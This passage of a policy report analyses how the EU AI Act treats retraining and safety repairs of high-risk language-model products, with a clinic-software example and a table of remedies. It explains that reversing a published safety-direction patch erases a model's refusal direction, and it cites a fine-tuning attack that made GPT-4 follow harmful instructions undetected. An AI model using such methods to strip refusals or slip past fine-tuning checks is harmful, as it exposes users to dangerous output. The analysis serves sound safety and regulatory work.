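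When a customer uses a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear who has modified the model, because the customer chooses the training examples but the supplier keeps the weights. The European Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which suggests the supplier could count as the modifier.

A company can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the provider. The clinic-software firm should check for such an exclusion before it chooses a model, because the exclusion would make it responsible for documenting training it knows nothing about.

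### Changing a high-risk system

The Act puts heavier duties on providers of *high-risk* systems. These include products that need an independent assessment under EU medical-device law, and systems for certain listed purposes, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Whether the firm's tool is high-risk depends largely on what the firm says it is for. A tool that only rewrites appointment reminders is unlikely to qualify, but one that recommends doses may well qualify.

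*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, lists three ways someone other than the original provider can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. They can put their own name or trademark on the system, modify it substantially, or give another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A clinic could therefore become a provider without changing any model weights if it started using a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first.

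A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If a hospital bought a high-risk product and substantially modified it by retraining it, the hospital would become the provider. If the clinic-software firm retrained its own product, it would remain the provider but might have to repeat the assessment.

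Inference-time methods don't avoid this problem. Schnurr suggests regulators look at changes to filters, safety thresholds and system prompts as well as fine-tuning. Even raising ALIGNBEAM's mixing weight could require a new assessment if it led the tool to refuse urgent questions and the firm hadn't planned for the change.

One of Schnurr's hypothetical cases shows why responsibility can be hard to assign after a change. A hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of an operation and another to warn staff if the patient gets worse afterwards. The warning system uses the risk estimate to set its alarm threshold. The risk model's supplier then retrains it on newer patients, within a plan it had declared in advance. The estimates improve for elderly patients, but the warning system becomes less reliable because its supplier tested it on the old estimates. Neither supplier has made a substantial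 modification, and the hospital may be the only party able to notice the fault.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The table gives the new dates, from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
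| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

### Does the law discourage retraining?

The postponement gives firms an incentive to leave older products unchanged. According to Cooley, a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the deadline can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Suppose the clinic-software firm's tool is a medical device, and in September 2028 the firm finds that the tool gives dangerous answers. The firm would keep its exemption from the Act if it did nothing, but would have to bring the whole system into compliance if it retrained the model and the repair counted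 as a significant design change. Device law and tort law would apply either way.

A light safety repair probably shouldn't count as a substantial modification, but the firm can't be sure. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, treats a modification as substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk in a way the original assessment didn't foresee. A repair that only adds refusals should not meet that definition. But when Aliev and colleagues tried the one-example repair, a model trained on science questions lost most of its accuracy. A similar loss in a medical model would create a new hazard, so the firm has to test for such damage before it can argue that the repair was routine.

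When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide also lets the manufacturer skip repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. This helps less with language models than with most products, because fine-tuning can alter answers on any subject. The firm would therefore struggle to show that some part of the model's behaviour was unaffected.

The best protection is to plan for repairs in advance, since a change foreseen in the original assessment isn't a substantial modification. The firm could state that it will retrain the model if the model's refusal rate falls below a set level. It could also specify the kinds of training examples it will use, the maximum learning rate, and the safety, over-refusal and medical tests the new version must pass. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad plan takes more work at the start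 but leaves the firm freer to act quickly later.

US medical-device law offers a similar route. A manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new application.

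EU device regulators have published examples and a flowchart for deciding which software changes are significant. According to its title, this guidance covers devices still on sale under certificates from the older device directives. Schnurr recommends it as a model for the AI Act, but the guidance doesn't settle whether a new device needs reassessment after safety training. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming.

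The law can also give a firm a reason to repair a model. Once the high-risk duties apply, providers must manage known risks and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a firm that knew about dangerous answers and left them in place could be in breach. The legal obstacle is strongest for the hospital that buys a finished product, because a substantial change would make it responsible for a system it didn't build. Schnurr identifies where the law is unclear, but his cases are hypothetical and he gives no evidence of how often this stops anyone from repairing a model. His paper also belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules on updates.

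### Remedies and their objections

Several measures would help deployers repair a model or find out whether it needs repair. The table compares the likely objections to each.

| Remedy | Cost | Enforceability | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the ancestor | Almost none | A comparison of weights can expose many false claims | Low |
| Published safety tests for fine-tuned models | Low for computing, higher for people to read answers | Repositories could require results, but suppliers could train on a public test | Attackers learn which models are weak |
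| Patches from the original developer | Testing on many different descendants | Developers could refuse to provide them, and deployers could fail to install them | Attackers could reverse the patch |
| Contract terms | Negotiation, and perhaps a higher price | Good if the contract specifies a test | Low |
| Deeper access for deployers | Support, security and checks on customers | Suppliers can withdraw access to a hosted model | High |

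*Disclosing the ancestor* should come first, because it takes little effort and makes several other measures possible. The clinic-software firm would then know which patches might fit its model, and whether the ancestor had any refusals to lose. Hugging Face already has a "base model" field, so a repository could refuse to list any fine-tuned model without an entry there. Some suppliers might resist, particularly if naming the ancestor revealed that they had broken its licence.

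*Published safety tests* would be most useful if the supplier put the same harmful and harmless questions to the ancestor and the specialised model. On the earlier cost assumptions, running 12,500 prompts through both 8-billion-parameter models would take less than $10 of computing. Checking the answers would cost much more, so a repository could require the tests only for widely used models. It could also keep some questions private so that suppliers can't train on them. The risk of misuse is a weak objection to publishing the tests, since an attacker who downloads a model can test it anyway.

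*Patches* from the original developer would spare each deployer the work of computing one. The developer of a popular model family could publish a version of the Safety Direction Adapter, which changes a weight table W by λv(vᵀW). But if an attacker sets λ to −1 and applies the patch to the ancestor, the new table is W − v(vᵀW). Because v has length 1,

vᵀ(W − v(vᵀW)) = vᵀW − vᵀW = 0,

so the table no longer produces any output along the safety direction. Releasing the patch would therefore give attackers a tool for weakening refusals. How much this adds to the danger is doubtful, since anyone with the weights can compute a similar direction from a few hundred prompts.

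A developer also couldn't promise that one patch would suit every descendant, so a deployer would still need to test the patched model.

Contracts can give a deployer some influence over training without access to the weights. Besides setting limits on failed refusals, the clinic-software firm could require its supplier to name the model's ancestor, give notice before changing the model, and cover losses caused by undisclosed changes. But a small firm has little bargaining power, and a large supplier may insist that the firm indemnify it. Clinics or software firms might get better terms by negotiating together, but a firm that downloads a free model has nobody to negotiate with.

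Deeper access raises the most serious safety objection, because customers could use it to weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions. Neither inspection of the training data nor classifiers for harmful text caught the attack. Suppliers could check customers' identities before granting access, but this would shut out some small firms and wouldn't catch an approved customer who lied.

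A supplier could instead offer a narrower service that only adds safety. The customer would send examples of requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, and the supplier would train the model, test it and reject any version that had become easier to misuse. A clinic could then correct its model's refusals without seeing the weights or controlling the training run. The supplier would need a test that distinguishes a legitimate request for a maximum dose from an attempt to get dangerous advice, and would probably need clinicians to help write it.
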